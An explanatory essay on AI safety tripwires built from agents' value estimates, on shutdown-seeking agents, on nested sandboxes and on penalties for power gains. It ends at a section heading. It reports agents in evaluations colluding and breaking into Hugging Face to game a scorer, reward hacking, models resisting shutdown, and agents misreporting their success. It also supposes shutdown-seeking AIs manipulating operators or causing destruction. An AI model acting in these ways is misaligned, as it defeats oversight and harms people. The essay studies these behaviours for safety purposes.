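# Using an Agent's Own Value Estimates as Tripwires for Dangerous Capability Gains

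## Predicted success as an alarm signal

Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned more reward. Many of these agents also continually predict how much reward is still to come. Language models, the text-producing systems behind most of today's AI agents, can state a similar prediction in words, and researchers can sometimes extract one from the numbers inside the network.

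One idea for catching dangerous AI abilities early is to set an alarm on the agent's prediction of its own success. If the prediction rises sharply when nobody expected it to, the agent pauses and a person checks what changed. An agent that has just gained a new ability, such as getting into a server it couldn't access before, will often expect to do better at its task. The prediction would rise even if the developers had never thought to test for that ability, and it might rise before the agent acted.

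As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested whether an alarm set on an agent's rising prediction of its own success can detect a dangerous capability gain. Such a gain is a rise in what the agent can actually do, whether from training, new tools or a discovery made during a run. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect and comes from formal theory and experiments on related problems.

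### What the alarm would watch

A robot earns a reward of 10 for bringing a parcel to a chute and nothing for failing. Its battery is low, and about half of such trips from its current position succeed. Its value estimate, the agent's prediction of the total future reward it will collect from its present situation, should therefore be 5. At the next junction, six trips in ten succeed if it turns left and three in ten if it turns right. Each turn has a Q-value, which is a value estimate for taking that action now and acting as usual afterwards. The Q-value is 6 for left and 3 for right. The robot's habit is to turn left, so its value estimate at the junction is 6.

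The critic, the part of the system that produces these estimates, learns from temporal-difference (TD) errors. After every step, it calculates the TD error by adding the reward just received to the new value estimate and subtracting the previous estimate. Reaching the junction gives 0 + 6 − 5 = +1, which means the outcome is slightly better than predicted. (Most real systems also shrink later rewards by a fixed factor per step, which this example ignores.) When the robot turns left and its camera picks up a service door right beside the chute, the estimate rises to 9.5 and the TD error is 0 + 9.5 − 6 = +3.5. A tripwire is an automatic check that pauses or stops a system when a set condition holds. A tripwire with a threshold of +3 would halt the robot when it sees the door, before it goes through.

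An accurate critic's TD errors average about zero, so a large one is almost by definition unexpected. *DeepADMR* (2023), a system for detecting problems in mobile network routing, computes the TD error live and treats a large value as a sign that conditions differ from training. In *Unveiling the Black Box* (2025), traces of TD error and Q-values from simulated cyber agents revealed instability and collapse that total reward did not show, often well before performance fell. These were failures, though, and a new skill may not show up in these signals as early.

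A deployed language model usually has no critic to monitor, but it has two rough counterparts, self-forecasts and probes. A self-forecast is the probability of success that the model states when asked about its own task. A probe is a small model trained to estimate one quantity from another model's internal activations, the numbers its network computes as it works. Language models tend to overrate themselves, and a self-forecast that is always near 100% can't rise sharply when the model gains a new capability. In the tests behind *CURA* (2026), an alarm system for agents that operate a desktop computer, the agent claimed success at the end of 64 of 71 failed tasks and declared failure in none.

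### Where tripwires come from

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom described tripwires as automatic checks that shut a system down if it crosses some line. A chapter summary from the IEET, a technology ethics institute, lists three kinds. Behavioural tripwires are placed around the system to catch attempts to break out. Ability tripwires are regular tests that trigger a shutdown if a skill is new, close to a danger level or improving too fast. Content tripwires monitor internal processing for suspicious changes, such as changes in how the system represents its goals. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading guide to the same chapter, adds that the tests should run without the system's knowledge. Bostrom warned that an advanced system might subvert a tripwire in some unforeseen way, and that developers might lose patience with one that kept interrupting their work.

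In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) distinguished semantic tripwires from technical ones. A semantic tripwire refers to the contents of the system's thoughts or plans, such as a plan to deceive its developers, while a technical tripwire refers only to facts about how the program runs, such as whether it has modified itself. They advised researchers to concentrate on technical tripwires because semantic ones require detailed knowledge of the system's algorithms, and most of the algorithms for future general AI did not exist yet.

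An alarm on predicted success is semantic by that definition. It also fits more than one of Bostrom's categories, since it reads the system's contents to learn about its abilities. The 2017 objection applies only in part. A critic's output is one number at a known place in the code, but with a language model somebody must first find or elicit the number. Babcock and colleagues also wanted to keep the workings of a semantic tripwire out of the program's readable memory, so that the program could not study them for workarounds. An alarm on predicted success instead relies on an estimate that the program itself produces, so the agent might underreport its real prospects, by choice or through training.

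With this design, nobody has to list the dangers in advance. *ProbGuard* (2025), by contrast, needs a written safety rule. It predicts the probability that an agent will stay within the rule and intervenes when that probability drops too low. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) criticized existing tripwire proposals because they all needed an explicit condition of this kind. It expressed doubt that any such condition would hold against a sufficiently intelligent agent and suggested agents that seek their own shutdown instead. A large, sudden rise in an agent's predicted success is still an explicit condition, but a very general one.

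Company safety policies use "tripwire" differently, to mean a capability level that testers look for from outside the model and that obliges the developer to put stronger safeguards in place (Karnofsky, 2024, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*).

Tests of that sort usually come before release, but they can be dangerous themselves. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the independent evaluator METR, found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation had communicated on a shared message board, and that 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents both revealed and used this ability during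 the test, so only a check on the run itself could have stopped them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the company's monitors of its models' written reasoning were not running on these evaluations, and estimates that they would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. An alarm also needs someone to act on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool flagged suspicious agent activity on June 27, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. It is unclear whether expected reward would have jumped. An accurate estimate would have started near zero, since 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The attack did not improve the agents' scores, so any rise in the estimate would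 have been mistaken, but an alarm triggered by that rise might still have stopped them.

### Four explanations for the same jump

The robot's estimate has just risen from 6 to 9.5, perhaps because overnight training taught it to work door handles, so that a closed door it used to roll past is now a route. The alarm is meant to detect capability gains like this, although most capability gains are harmless and many are the purpose of the training.

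Perhaps, instead, the robot has found that it can hold the parcel's barcode up to the chute's scanner through the doorway and collect its reward of 10 without delivering anything. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high proxy reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. The proxy reward is the score that drives training, as opposed to the true reward, which is the outcome the designers wanted. A value estimate predicts proxy reward, so it rises for a hack just as it would for honest success. Hacking can also accompany a gain in capability. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that more capable agents often earned higher proxy reward and lower true reward than weaker ones. An alarm that catches a hack is therefore useful even if the agent poses no danger to the outside world. Detecting hacks is a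 separate research field, where false alarms are also a problem. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, cut the frequency of hacking by up to 54.6% in controlled scenarios but report that the burden of false positives, among other things, made this harder in practice.

A robot's predicted success may also rise because a cleaner propped the door open, which makes the task easier without giving the robot any new ability. Any detector that looks for departures from the usual can raise this kind of false alarm. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) describes a general monitor that records the normal ranges of simple statistics, such as how often objects move or vanish in a video game, and goes off when a run leaves those ranges. It missed 3% of 295 failures in the game Seaquest and none of 46 in a task of managing server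 capacity, but it responds to change whether or not anything has gone wrong.

Finally, the critic may predict a high value when there is no door, because low sun on a wall has produced an image unlike anything in its training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that agents trained on fixed records of past behaviour can choose actions those records do not support, because the critic extrapolates badly and predicts a high value for them. Such errors are a problem for a tripwire because new abilities tend to lead agents into unfamiliar situations, where a critic is least reliable.

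An investigator can tell these explanations apart with some work. Testing last week's agent and today's on the same fixed set of situations rules out the propped door. Letting the agent proceed inside a sealed copy of the environment exposes the imaginary one, since the reward never comes. Counting the parcels that actually arrive, separately from the training score, exposes the barcode trick. But these checks all come after the alarm, which reads +3.5 in every case.

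### Dangerous abilities that leave the estimate alone

Suppose the robot's training also leaves it able to copy the access codes from staff badges. If no parcel route needs a badge, the new ability adds nothing to expected deliveries and the value estimate does not change. The same would be true of a coding agent that is rewarded for fixing bugs but also learns to manipulate people. A new ability raises the value estimate only if it helps with the rewarded task, as the agent currently expects to pursue it. The estimate may therefore rise early enough for people to act, or it may not rise until someone gives the agent a different task with fewer checks.

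An agent that already expects to succeed gives little warning either. An estimate of 9.8 out of 10 can rise by at most 0.2.

A critic that learns purely from experience raises its estimate only after the reward has come in. Suppose the robot's estimate is 5 when it finds a way to deliver every time, and the critic moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each result. The first success raises the estimate to 5.5 and the second to 5.95, and this gradual rise doesn't pass 9 until the sixteenth. An alarm on the TD error would do better, since the first unexpected delivery produces a reading of +5, but by then the robot has already used the method once. An estimate can give a warning before the first use when the agent can foresee consequences. This includes agents that plan with a model of the world, those whose critics generalise well from similar cases, and perhaps language models that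 reason about what a discovery would let them do.

### How many alarms would be real

Calibration is agreement between predicted and actual success rates. A well-calibrated agent completes about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance of success. A poorly calibrated agent can still provide a useful tripwire, since if it overrates itself by a constant amount, its estimates will still jump when its actual chances do. It matters more that the jumps separate dangerous runs from ordinary ones. This is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested whether language models could predict that a training run was about to fail. Two OpenAI models had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.74 when they saw the stretch shortly before the failure, compared with 0.53 to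 0.56 when they saw only the opening stretch or the run's settings.

AUROC leaves out how rare the positive cases are. For that one needs the false alarm rate, the share of harmless runs in which the alarm goes off. Suppose that one run in 10,000 contains a dangerous capability gain, and that the alarm catches 90% of those while going off in 1% of harmless runs. A million runs then look like this:

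| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous gain | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No dangerous gain | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms (0.9%) are real, even though the detector is good, with an AUROC of at least 0.89. To make half of its alarms real at the same catch rate, the developer would have to reduce false alarms to about one in every 11,000 harmless runs.

The figure of one dangerous run in 10,000 is only an illustration. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives some reason to expect a low rate, because large sudden jumps are rare in technology generally, and even on narrow tasks AI performance almost never goes from chance to above 90% in one step of scaling. This evidence is about successive models, not separate runs of one model, so it can't be used to estimate the rate. Existing monitors work with much higher false-alarm rates.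 *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* allowed one false alarm per five healthy runs, in a test where a third of the runs failed. With the same allowance and dangerous runs at one in 10,000, a monitor that caught 90% of them would be right about once in 2,200 alarms. Repeated checks add to the false alarms. If an alarm checks the estimate 500 times in a run and each check has an independent 0.1% chance of a false positive, it will go off in 39% of harmless runs.

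An alarm that is wrong 99% of the time may still be worth having. Since the July incident, OpenAI expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If each of the 10,089 alarms took the full half hour, checking them would take about 56 hours of work per real case, a small burden compared with a break-in. It would be harder to keep people attentive through an average of 111 false alarms for each real one. Babcock and colleagues warned that developers might ignore or disable a tripwire that seemed to give false positives, "to disastrous effect".

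One remedy for false alarms is to require two signals at once. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), which predicts when a named ability will appear during training, combines a reading from inside the network with a measure of behaviour, because either one alone gave false alarms under some conditions. Whether the method works on frontier models is still open. Another remedy is to set the threshold carefully, and developers can measure false alarms on ordinary runs to do so. *CURA* sets its threshold from successful runs alone, with a statistical guarantee on the false alarm rate. Measuring how many dangerous capability gains an alarm catches is harder, because it requires examples of such gains, and no one has yet tested a value-estimate alarm on one.

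### The closest existing designs

The closest working system watches for the opposite change, a value estimate that stalls or falls. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot arm on five tasks, including inserting tubes and folding towels, and had software intervene in place of the human supervisor when this happened. A plain threshold on the estimate proved unsuitable because a robot routinely passes through low-value moments, such as when it shifts its grip. The trigger instead adds up how far recent gains in value have fallen short of an expected rate of progress, then multiplies the total by 1 − V, the distance still to go, where V is the current estimate and 1 is success. Compared with the strongest baseline, the system reduced human intervention from 34.3% to 14.6% of steps and raised average success from 81% to 88%. The reduction in intervention is large, but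 the gain in success could be luck because it rests on 20 trials per task.

A tripwire for rising estimates could use the trend but not the rest of the method. Waiting for several steps of evidence delays a stalled robot by a few seconds, but a tripwire that waits could fire too late if the agent uses its new ability in the meantime. The factor 1 − V also weakens the signal when the agent is close to success, which is where a dangerous shortcut would put it.

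*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) shares the tripwire's goal of stopping an agent before it tries a novel scheme, and also relies on a fall in the agent's value estimate. The agent is a version of AIXI, an idealised learner that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a huge loss, −L, is also possible. Long experience of good rewards makes the loss seem unlikely, but only in familiar situations. Suppose L is 1,000 and a new scheme has a 99% chance of the top reward and a 1% chance of the loss, lasting in either case. An ordinary agent that knows no reward below 0 values the scheme at 0.99 and goes ahead. The handcuffed agent values it at 0.99 − 10, or about −9, and keeps to its routine. If the value of even its best option falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a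 trusted mentor, human or machine, until its confidence returns.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that such an agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor, and that it never causes a sufficiently simple kind of event, dangerous or not, by its own choice unless a mentor has caused it before. The proofs assume that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment, and the safety result depends on how safely the mentors act. AIXI is also incomputable, so nobody can build the agent as written. Unlike an alarm on rising estimates, the check does not depend on the agent recognising a new scheme as profitable or reporting it as such, because novelty itself lowers the estimate.

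## Agents designed to shut themselves down once capable enough

Nobody else has to read an agent's value estimate if the agent shuts itself down in response to it. Suppose an agent prefers shutdown to work but is normally too weak to reach its own off switch, so working is its best option. Once it becomes capable enough to reach the switch, it expects to do better by using it and shuts itself down. The idea goes back to *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, in which Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter asked how AIXI, the idealised learner behind the golden-handcuffs design, would treat its own death.

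### Death as a reward of zero

AIXI predicts its next observation by averaging over its hypotheses, each of which is a program. Some programs stop producing output partway through, and no algorithm can filter out all of them, so AIXI's probabilities for the next observation may add up to less than 100%. If it gives 60% to one observation, 30% to another and nothing to the rest, 10% is missing. Martin and colleagues interpret this 10% as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die, meaning that it will observe nothing more and take no more actions.

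The agent estimates value by multiplying each possible future reward by its probability and adding up the results. The missing 10% of probability adds nothing to the sum, so the agent behaves exactly as if death were a state that it can never leave and that gives a reward of 0 at every step (Theorem 5). Nobody has to program a value for death, because the calculation already sets it to 0.

Certain death is worth 0 to the agent, so whether the agent chooses it depends on what the alternatives are worth. In Theorem 7, the agent knows its environment and never receives a negative reward, and it avoids death as long as some other action is worth more than 0. In Theorem 8, all rewards are negative, so every way of staying alive is worth less than 0 and the agent takes certain death whenever it is available. In the standard theory, subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change the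 agent's behaviour. Here, shifting the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 turns death from the worst outcome into the best, because death is still worth 0.

Programmers have produced a similar effect by accident. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of tests for algorithms that learn from demonstrations, points out that many implementations wrongly value the end of an episode at 0. The agent then prolongs the episode if its other rewards are positive and hurries to end it if they are negative. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports that agents with positive rewards ran to the time limit in every environment and never learned the task. Negative rewards worked better where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. Where an episode could end in other ways, agents with negative rewards finished sooner but succeeded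 less often. So the sign of the reward can affect ordinary learning agents as well as AIXI, although these agents needed no special ability to end an episode.

### An alarm with no written condition

Martin and colleagues argued that an agent that seeks its own death could serve as a tripwire without anyone having to write, check or enforce a condition. Once the agent is competent enough to destroy itself, it has a reason to do so instead of improving itself further. They called the proposal tentative and warned that such an agent would itself be a safety risk. Theorem 8 also covers only a death that is certain and immediately available. The argument that the tripwire would trigger at some level of competence is informal, but a small calculation shows how it could work.

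Suppose ordinary work is worth −1 to the agent, a successful shutdown 0, and a failed attempt −1.5. If the agent thinks an attempt would succeed with probability *p*, trying is worth −1.5 × (1 − *p*). This is better than ordinary work when *p* is more than one third.

| Agent's estimated chance of success | Value of trying | Value of working | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.35 | −1 | Work |
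| 30% | −1.05 | −1 | Work |
| 40% | −0.90 | −1 | Try |
| 80% | −0.30 | −1 | Try |

The agent's value estimate stays at −1 until *p* reaches one third. It starts to rise just as the agent starts to try, so the attempt itself serves as the warning.

Designers can move the threshold by changing the penalty for failure. If a failed attempt is worth −1.1, the agent tries whenever its chance of success is above 9%. If it is worth −10, the agent waits until that chance is above 90%. The signs of the rewards also matter. If adding 2 to the rewards for work and failure makes them +1 and +0.5, while shutdown stays at 0, the agent never tries at any chance of success.

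The threshold applies to the agent's own estimate, but the danger depends on its actual ability. Suppose the agent tries to break out once it estimates its chance of success at one in three, and its real chance starts at zero and rises by ten percentage points a month. An agent with accurate estimates makes its first attempt in the fourth month. An overconfident agent that doubles its chances tries in the second month, when its real chance is about one in six. It will probably fail, but the failure does little harm, and the operators learn that something is changing. An underconfident agent that halves its chances waits until the seventh month, when its real chance is two in three. By then it has been able to break out with better odds than the designers meant to allow for more than three months without triggering an alarm.

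Overconfidence is therefore the safer error, and the usual one in language models. But an agent that is always sure of success will always try, so its attempts will provide no evidence about its abilities.

### What survival teaches the agent

An agent that learns from its own experience has a systematic reason to underestimate its chance of dying. Suppose AIXI considers two hypotheses, a risky one in which every step carries a 10% chance of death, and a safe twin that predicts the same observations in the same proportions but no deaths. Whenever the agent survives a step, the safe twin gave a probability about 1.11 times as high to what it observed, so the odds shift towards the safe twin by that factor. After 50 steps, the total shift is a factor of about 194. Nothing can shift the odds back, because only the agent's death would favour the risky hypothesis, and the agent can't learn from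 that. This is Theorem 10. Theorem 11 adds that AIXI's estimated chance of dying, on the course of action it actually follows, shrinks towards zero whatever the true chance is.

The belief does not extend to actions that the agent has avoided. Martin and colleagues give the example of an agent beside a cliff that never jumps. Its observations are the same whether or not a jump would be fatal, so it goes on thinking that a jump might kill it.

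This is a problem for an agent that is supposed to shut itself down, because it remembers only failed attempts. A success would have ended it. An agent that starts by estimating a 40% chance of success may fail a few times, lower its estimate below one third and go back to work. If its skills then improve until the same method would succeed, it may never find out, because it has stopped trying. The alarm then comes late or not at all. A shutdown button that the agent has never touched avoids this problem, as the cliff does, because the agent has no failed attempts to learn from. The problem is also smaller in ordinary training, where software outside the agent records each shutdown and starts a new episode, so the data include successes.

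Hutter has since questioned whether the missing probability should be read as a chance of death. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue that it is just as natural to read it as ignorance, since a hypothesis that stops making predictions leaves the agent with no idea what comes next. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. One way to handle ignorance is to assume the worst. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the worst continuation is 0 forever, and the agent's values are the same as before. If rewards lie between −1 and 0, the worst continuation is −1 forever, and the attraction to death in Theorem 8 disappears. They do not claim that this pessimism is justified. But the choice of interpretation can reverse the agent's behaviour, so a designer who wants an agent to seek shutdown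 would do better to make shutdown an explicit goal.

### Shutdown as an explicit goal

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes an AI whose only final goal is to shut down. The AI operates in an "unfriendly environment", where it can't shut down unless it develops a dangerous ability or does what people ask. If the designers are worried about hacking, they lock the shutdown button in a safe that anyone who cracks its cryptographic codes can open. They also offer to open the safe in return for completed work. If they are worried about internet access, they put the shutdown procedure on a website.

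Shutdown is appealing as a goal partly because it is easier to define than a goal such as human flourishing. Designers could define it as computing use below some threshold and train the AI by rewarding it whenever it presses a button. Shutdown also ends the agent's activity, whereas an AI with the goal of making a thousand paperclips can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so it may go on counting them and making spares.

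Goldstein and Robinson spend the most time on the objection that the AI might manipulate people, which Nate Soares and colleagues raised in 2015. The threat of shutdown gives most AIs a reason to behave, but this one wants to be shut down, so it has a reason to alarm or annoy people until they switch it off. Goldstein and Robinson imagine an AI that is supposed to draw cute animals and starts producing disturbing pictures instead. They reply that the operators can switch it off and design the next version's environment better. For example, misbehaviour could lead to a "slow shutdown", which leaves the AI with too little computing power to manipulate anyone but does not quite give it what it wants, so that doing the work would be the quicker way to get shut down. This is a reasonable answer to disturbing pictures, but it is less convincing when the first provocation does serious harm, and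 an agent looking for a reaction has some reason to choose a provocation its operators can't ignore.

### One sandbox inside another

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) describes an AI that runs in two nested sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that any ability that would worry the designers is enough to get out of it. A simple, fast and reliable off switch sits just outside the inner sandbox. The outer sandbox is as strong as the designers can make it. The AI's main goal is to shut itself down with the switch, and its second goal is to help people through a restricted channel such as text messages.

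The designers detect unrestricted internet access by setting up a public web page and telling the AI that a single visit will open the inner sandbox. They detect skill at manipulation with puzzles about what other people are thinking, which should be easier to solve than manipulating the operators. Conitzer calls this a tripwire that the AI wants to succeed. Under ordinary monitoring, an AI may prefer to avoid detection, but this AI gains nothing by hiding an ability that would let it out of the inner sandbox.

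The AI checks and enforces the shutdown condition, but people still specify it when they decide what opens the inner sandbox. If they overlook a dangerous ability, there may be no puzzle or web page that detects it. An alarm on the agent's value estimate for its ordinary task doesn't require people to list dangerous abilities, but it misses abilities that don't help with the task.

Conitzer also sets out what would have to be true for the scheme to work. For every dangerous combination of abilities:

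1. A lower level of the same abilities is enough to break out of the inner sandbox.
2. Developers will test an AI that lies between the two levels, and finish testing it, before they try anything stronger.
3. That AI will immediately break out and press the button.
4. People will then stop building stronger AI.

If all four assumptions hold, nobody builds the dangerous AI, because a weaker one shuts itself down first, which halts development. The proof takes two lines, and Conitzer presents it mainly to show how much the scheme assumes. Evidence that AI performance rarely jumps from chance to mastery in one step of scaling gives some support to the second assumption, but the third and fourth are harder to defend.

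### How the shutdown could go wrong

An agent that cares only about its own shutdown may not care what it destroys to achieve it. Goldstein and Robinson mention an AI with access to a bomb, and one that regards all its copies as itself and tries to destroy the world so that none survives. Conitzer mainly proposes making the clean exit the easiest one and telling the AI that breaking out of the outer sandbox is not an acceptable substitute. The wording of the goal also matters. An AI told to press the button may find a way to press it and keep running, while an AI told to stop running may ignore the button and find a more destructive method. Conitzer suggests combining the two, so that the goal is to press the button and thereby shut down.

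The agent might also try to disempower people first, in case a failed shutdown attempt left it no chance to try again. Goldstein and Robinson answer that people would be more likely to block a takeover than a shutdown attempt, and that anyone who noticed the takeover could just let the AI shut down. They also expect that an AI that built helpers to finish its work sooner would give them a shutdown goal too, because it would face the same control problem that people do. That assumes the AI cares what its helpers do after it shuts down, which an AI whose only goal is shutdown might not.

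Even an agent that can reach the button safely may not press it immediately. Earlier training may have taught it to complete every objective it receives, so it might finish its second task before pressing the button and make major changes in the world along the way. Conitzer also considers an AI that pauses to help other AIs shut down because it reasons that similar AIs will then do the same for it.

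A more ordinary cause of delay is the way people give rewards. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that rewards learned from human choices tend to credit steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself. If the goal is shutdown, the AI may stay on to keep collecting credit for the steps. If pressing the shutdown button earns 10 once and standing next to it earns 0.1 per step, standing there earns more in total after more than 100 steps, unless the agent discounts later rewards heavily. The shutdown case is hypothetical, but Marklund and colleagues cite a real agent that played the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward. It climbed to the top rung of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there indefinitely. Rewards that stay below zero at every step, as in Theorem 8, would remove this particular incentive, because each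 step of waiting would reduce the agent's total reward.

The scheme could also fail because of what people do after the agent shuts itself down. Goldstein and Robinson count an early shutdown as useful information, since the designers learn that the environment was too easy to escape and can improve it. Conitzer accepts a restart if people have studied what happened and have good reason to be comfortable continuing. But if they only strengthen the inner sandbox and switch the AI back on, they have removed the safeguard, and competition between developers could lead them to do this repeatedly. The risk is realistic, since OpenAI's staff carried on after the warning in June 2026, and a shutdown would give developers more reason to carry on because, unlike that warning, it would leave them without a working system.

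An AI that spends all its time on escape attempts is also a poor product, because it does no useful work. Conitzer expects that designers could make it give up after a short while, as the extra penalty for failure does in the one-third example. Goldstein and Robinson suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs only during development and deploying AIs with ordinary goals, but they acknowledge that the deployed AIs would have no tripwire of this kind.

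Finally, training may produce an agent with an unintended goal. An AI rewarded for pressing a shutdown button may come to value pressing the button for its own sake, which gives it a reason to disconnect the button so that it can keep pressing. Or it may learn to maximise the number of times it is shut down, which gives it a reason to make sure somebody keeps turning it back on.

Whether an agent trained to shut itself down would do so in a new situation depends on how well its trained goals carry over. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a 2023 model by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár in which trained goals do not carry over at all. In the model, an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that produces the best behaviour in training. For every such function that favours shutdown in a new situation, there is another that differs only in swapping the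 reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. Under the second function, an agent that cares enough about the future will prefer to stay on. The more such states there are, the less likely the agent is to choose shutdown. Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because modern systems learn general features. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one. If this is right, a trained shutdown goal would also be more likely to survive outside training.

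Tests of language models give partial support to this more optimistic view. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, in which models working through maths problems learned that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable of the 13 models, all from 2025, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to comply, and the resistance disappeared. But these models were following an order during a harmless task. A shutdown-seeking AI has to act without an order, when nobody has noticed that it has become dangerous. None of the three proposals includes an experiment that tests this.

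### A rule inside the planner

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, took a more explicit approach in a list of safety principles for a novel. He explained in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (2022) that he was writing the list in one afternoon. *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* identifies the novel as *mad investor chaos and the woman of asmodeus*. In the novel, one world has plans for a limited AI in case of emergency, with as many safeguards as the people there can devise.

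One principle is that the AI should score outcomes between 0 and 1, with everyday outcomes covering most of that range, so that nothing looks vastly better or worse than usual. Probabilities also have a floor, with a suggested value of one in a million. If a possibility falls below the floor but still seems to matter to a plan's expected utility (its average score, weighted by probability), the AI should raise an exception, an error that interrupts the calculation. An AI that can't find a good enough plan without relying on such remote possibilities is a cause for concern.

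If the scores stay between 0 and 1, a one-in-a-million event can change a plan's expected utility by at most one millionth, so the exception should almost never occur. It would occur if the limit on scores had failed somewhere or a huge number of remote possibilities were adding up, and either would be a good reason to stop. The golden-handcuffs agent is designed to break the principle with its imagined huge loss.

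Unlike a shutdown goal, the rule has a threshold that anyone can read and check. It also tracks the agent's value estimates rather than its capability, so a plan that relies on a new ability and has a 95% chance of success would not trigger it, however dangerous the ability.

Although an agent with non-negative rewards avoids death under Theorem 7, an agent with scores between 0 and 1 can still seek shutdown if shutdown has its own score. If a failed attempt scores 0, ordinary work one third and a successful shutdown 1, the agent again tries as soon as its estimated chance of success passes one third. But the people in the novel want an AI that lets its operators press the off switch without trying to make them press it.

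## Measuring gains in power from changes in value estimates

If the parcel robot learns to copy access codes from staff badges, its value estimate stays the same as long as no parcel route needs a badge. If the robot also kept value estimates for other goals that the codes would help with, such as getting into every room, those estimates would rise. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Alex Turner introduced in 2018, uses extra estimates of this kind to penalise an agent for actions that change how well it could achieve goals it isn't pursuing.

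### A price on changed options

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) starts from the problem that designers often get the reward slightly wrong. The designers can correct it later, but that doesn't help if the agent has already wrecked, for example, the factory it works in. Broken equipment is bad for almost any goal that involves the factory. So an agent that stays able to achieve many arbitrary goals will probably stay able to achieve the right one, even if nobody has written it down.

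The designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, and it learns Q-values for each. These Q-values assume that after the next action the agent would pursue the auxiliary goal as well as possible. The agent's reward for an action then becomes:

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

- *s* is the current situation and *a* is the action.
- R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for the task.
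- ∅ means doing nothing for one step.
- Qᵢ(s, a) is the Q-value of the action for auxiliary goal number *i*.
- Σ adds up the results for all the auxiliary goals.
- The vertical bars give the size of a change, whether it is a rise or a fall.
- λ is a weight that the designers choose. A higher λ makes the agent more cautious.

Suppose an agent estimates that doing nothing is worth 10 for each of two auxiliary goals. A routine action moves the estimates to 10.2 and 9.9. The absolute changes add up to 0.3, or 0.015 of the original total of 20. Seizing a resource moves the estimates to 18 and 17. Those changes add up to 15, or 0.75 of the original total. With λ at 0.67, the default in the 2019 experiments, the agent's penalty is 0.01 for the routine action and 0.50 for the seizure.

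The agent incurs the 0.50 penalty only once. On the next step, doing nothing is already worth 18 and 17, so keeping the resource adds no further penalty. If the resource adds 0.2 to the ordinary reward at every step, the added reward exceeds the penalty after three steps.

### The same number as an alarm

An alarm could use the fraction directly. A threshold of 0.2 would allow the routine action but pause the agent for the seizure, however large the expected reward. Because the Q-values describe an action the agent has not yet taken, the alarm could pause the agent before the seizure.

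An agent trained on the penalty learns to prefer plans that score low on it. Some of those plans are harmless, and others exploit mistakes in the auxiliary estimates. If the measure never enters the agent's reward, training doesn't push the agent towards such plans, so a low reading is better evidence that nothing is wrong. But the agent then has no reason to be cautious and would probably set off more alarms. The advantage disappears if the alarm pauses the agent during training and the pauses reduce its reward, because the agent then learns to avoid them.

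The formula would need changes to work as an alarm. Finishing a task can end the episode, which cuts every auxiliary estimate to zero and gives a reading of 1, higher than the reading for the seizure. An alarm for gains in power should therefore count only rises. It would also need to catch slow gains. Thirty actions that each raise the estimates by 2% would raise them by 81%, though no reading would exceed 0.02. The penalty would add up over these actions, but an alarm that checks each action separately against a higher threshold would never go off.

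The formula also misses most abilities gained through training. If the robot learns overnight to work door handles, it can open a door now or one step later, so the estimates for acting and for waiting rise together and the difference between them barely changes. The developers would have to compare today's auxiliary estimates with last week's in the same situations to detect the new skill.

### Five small worlds

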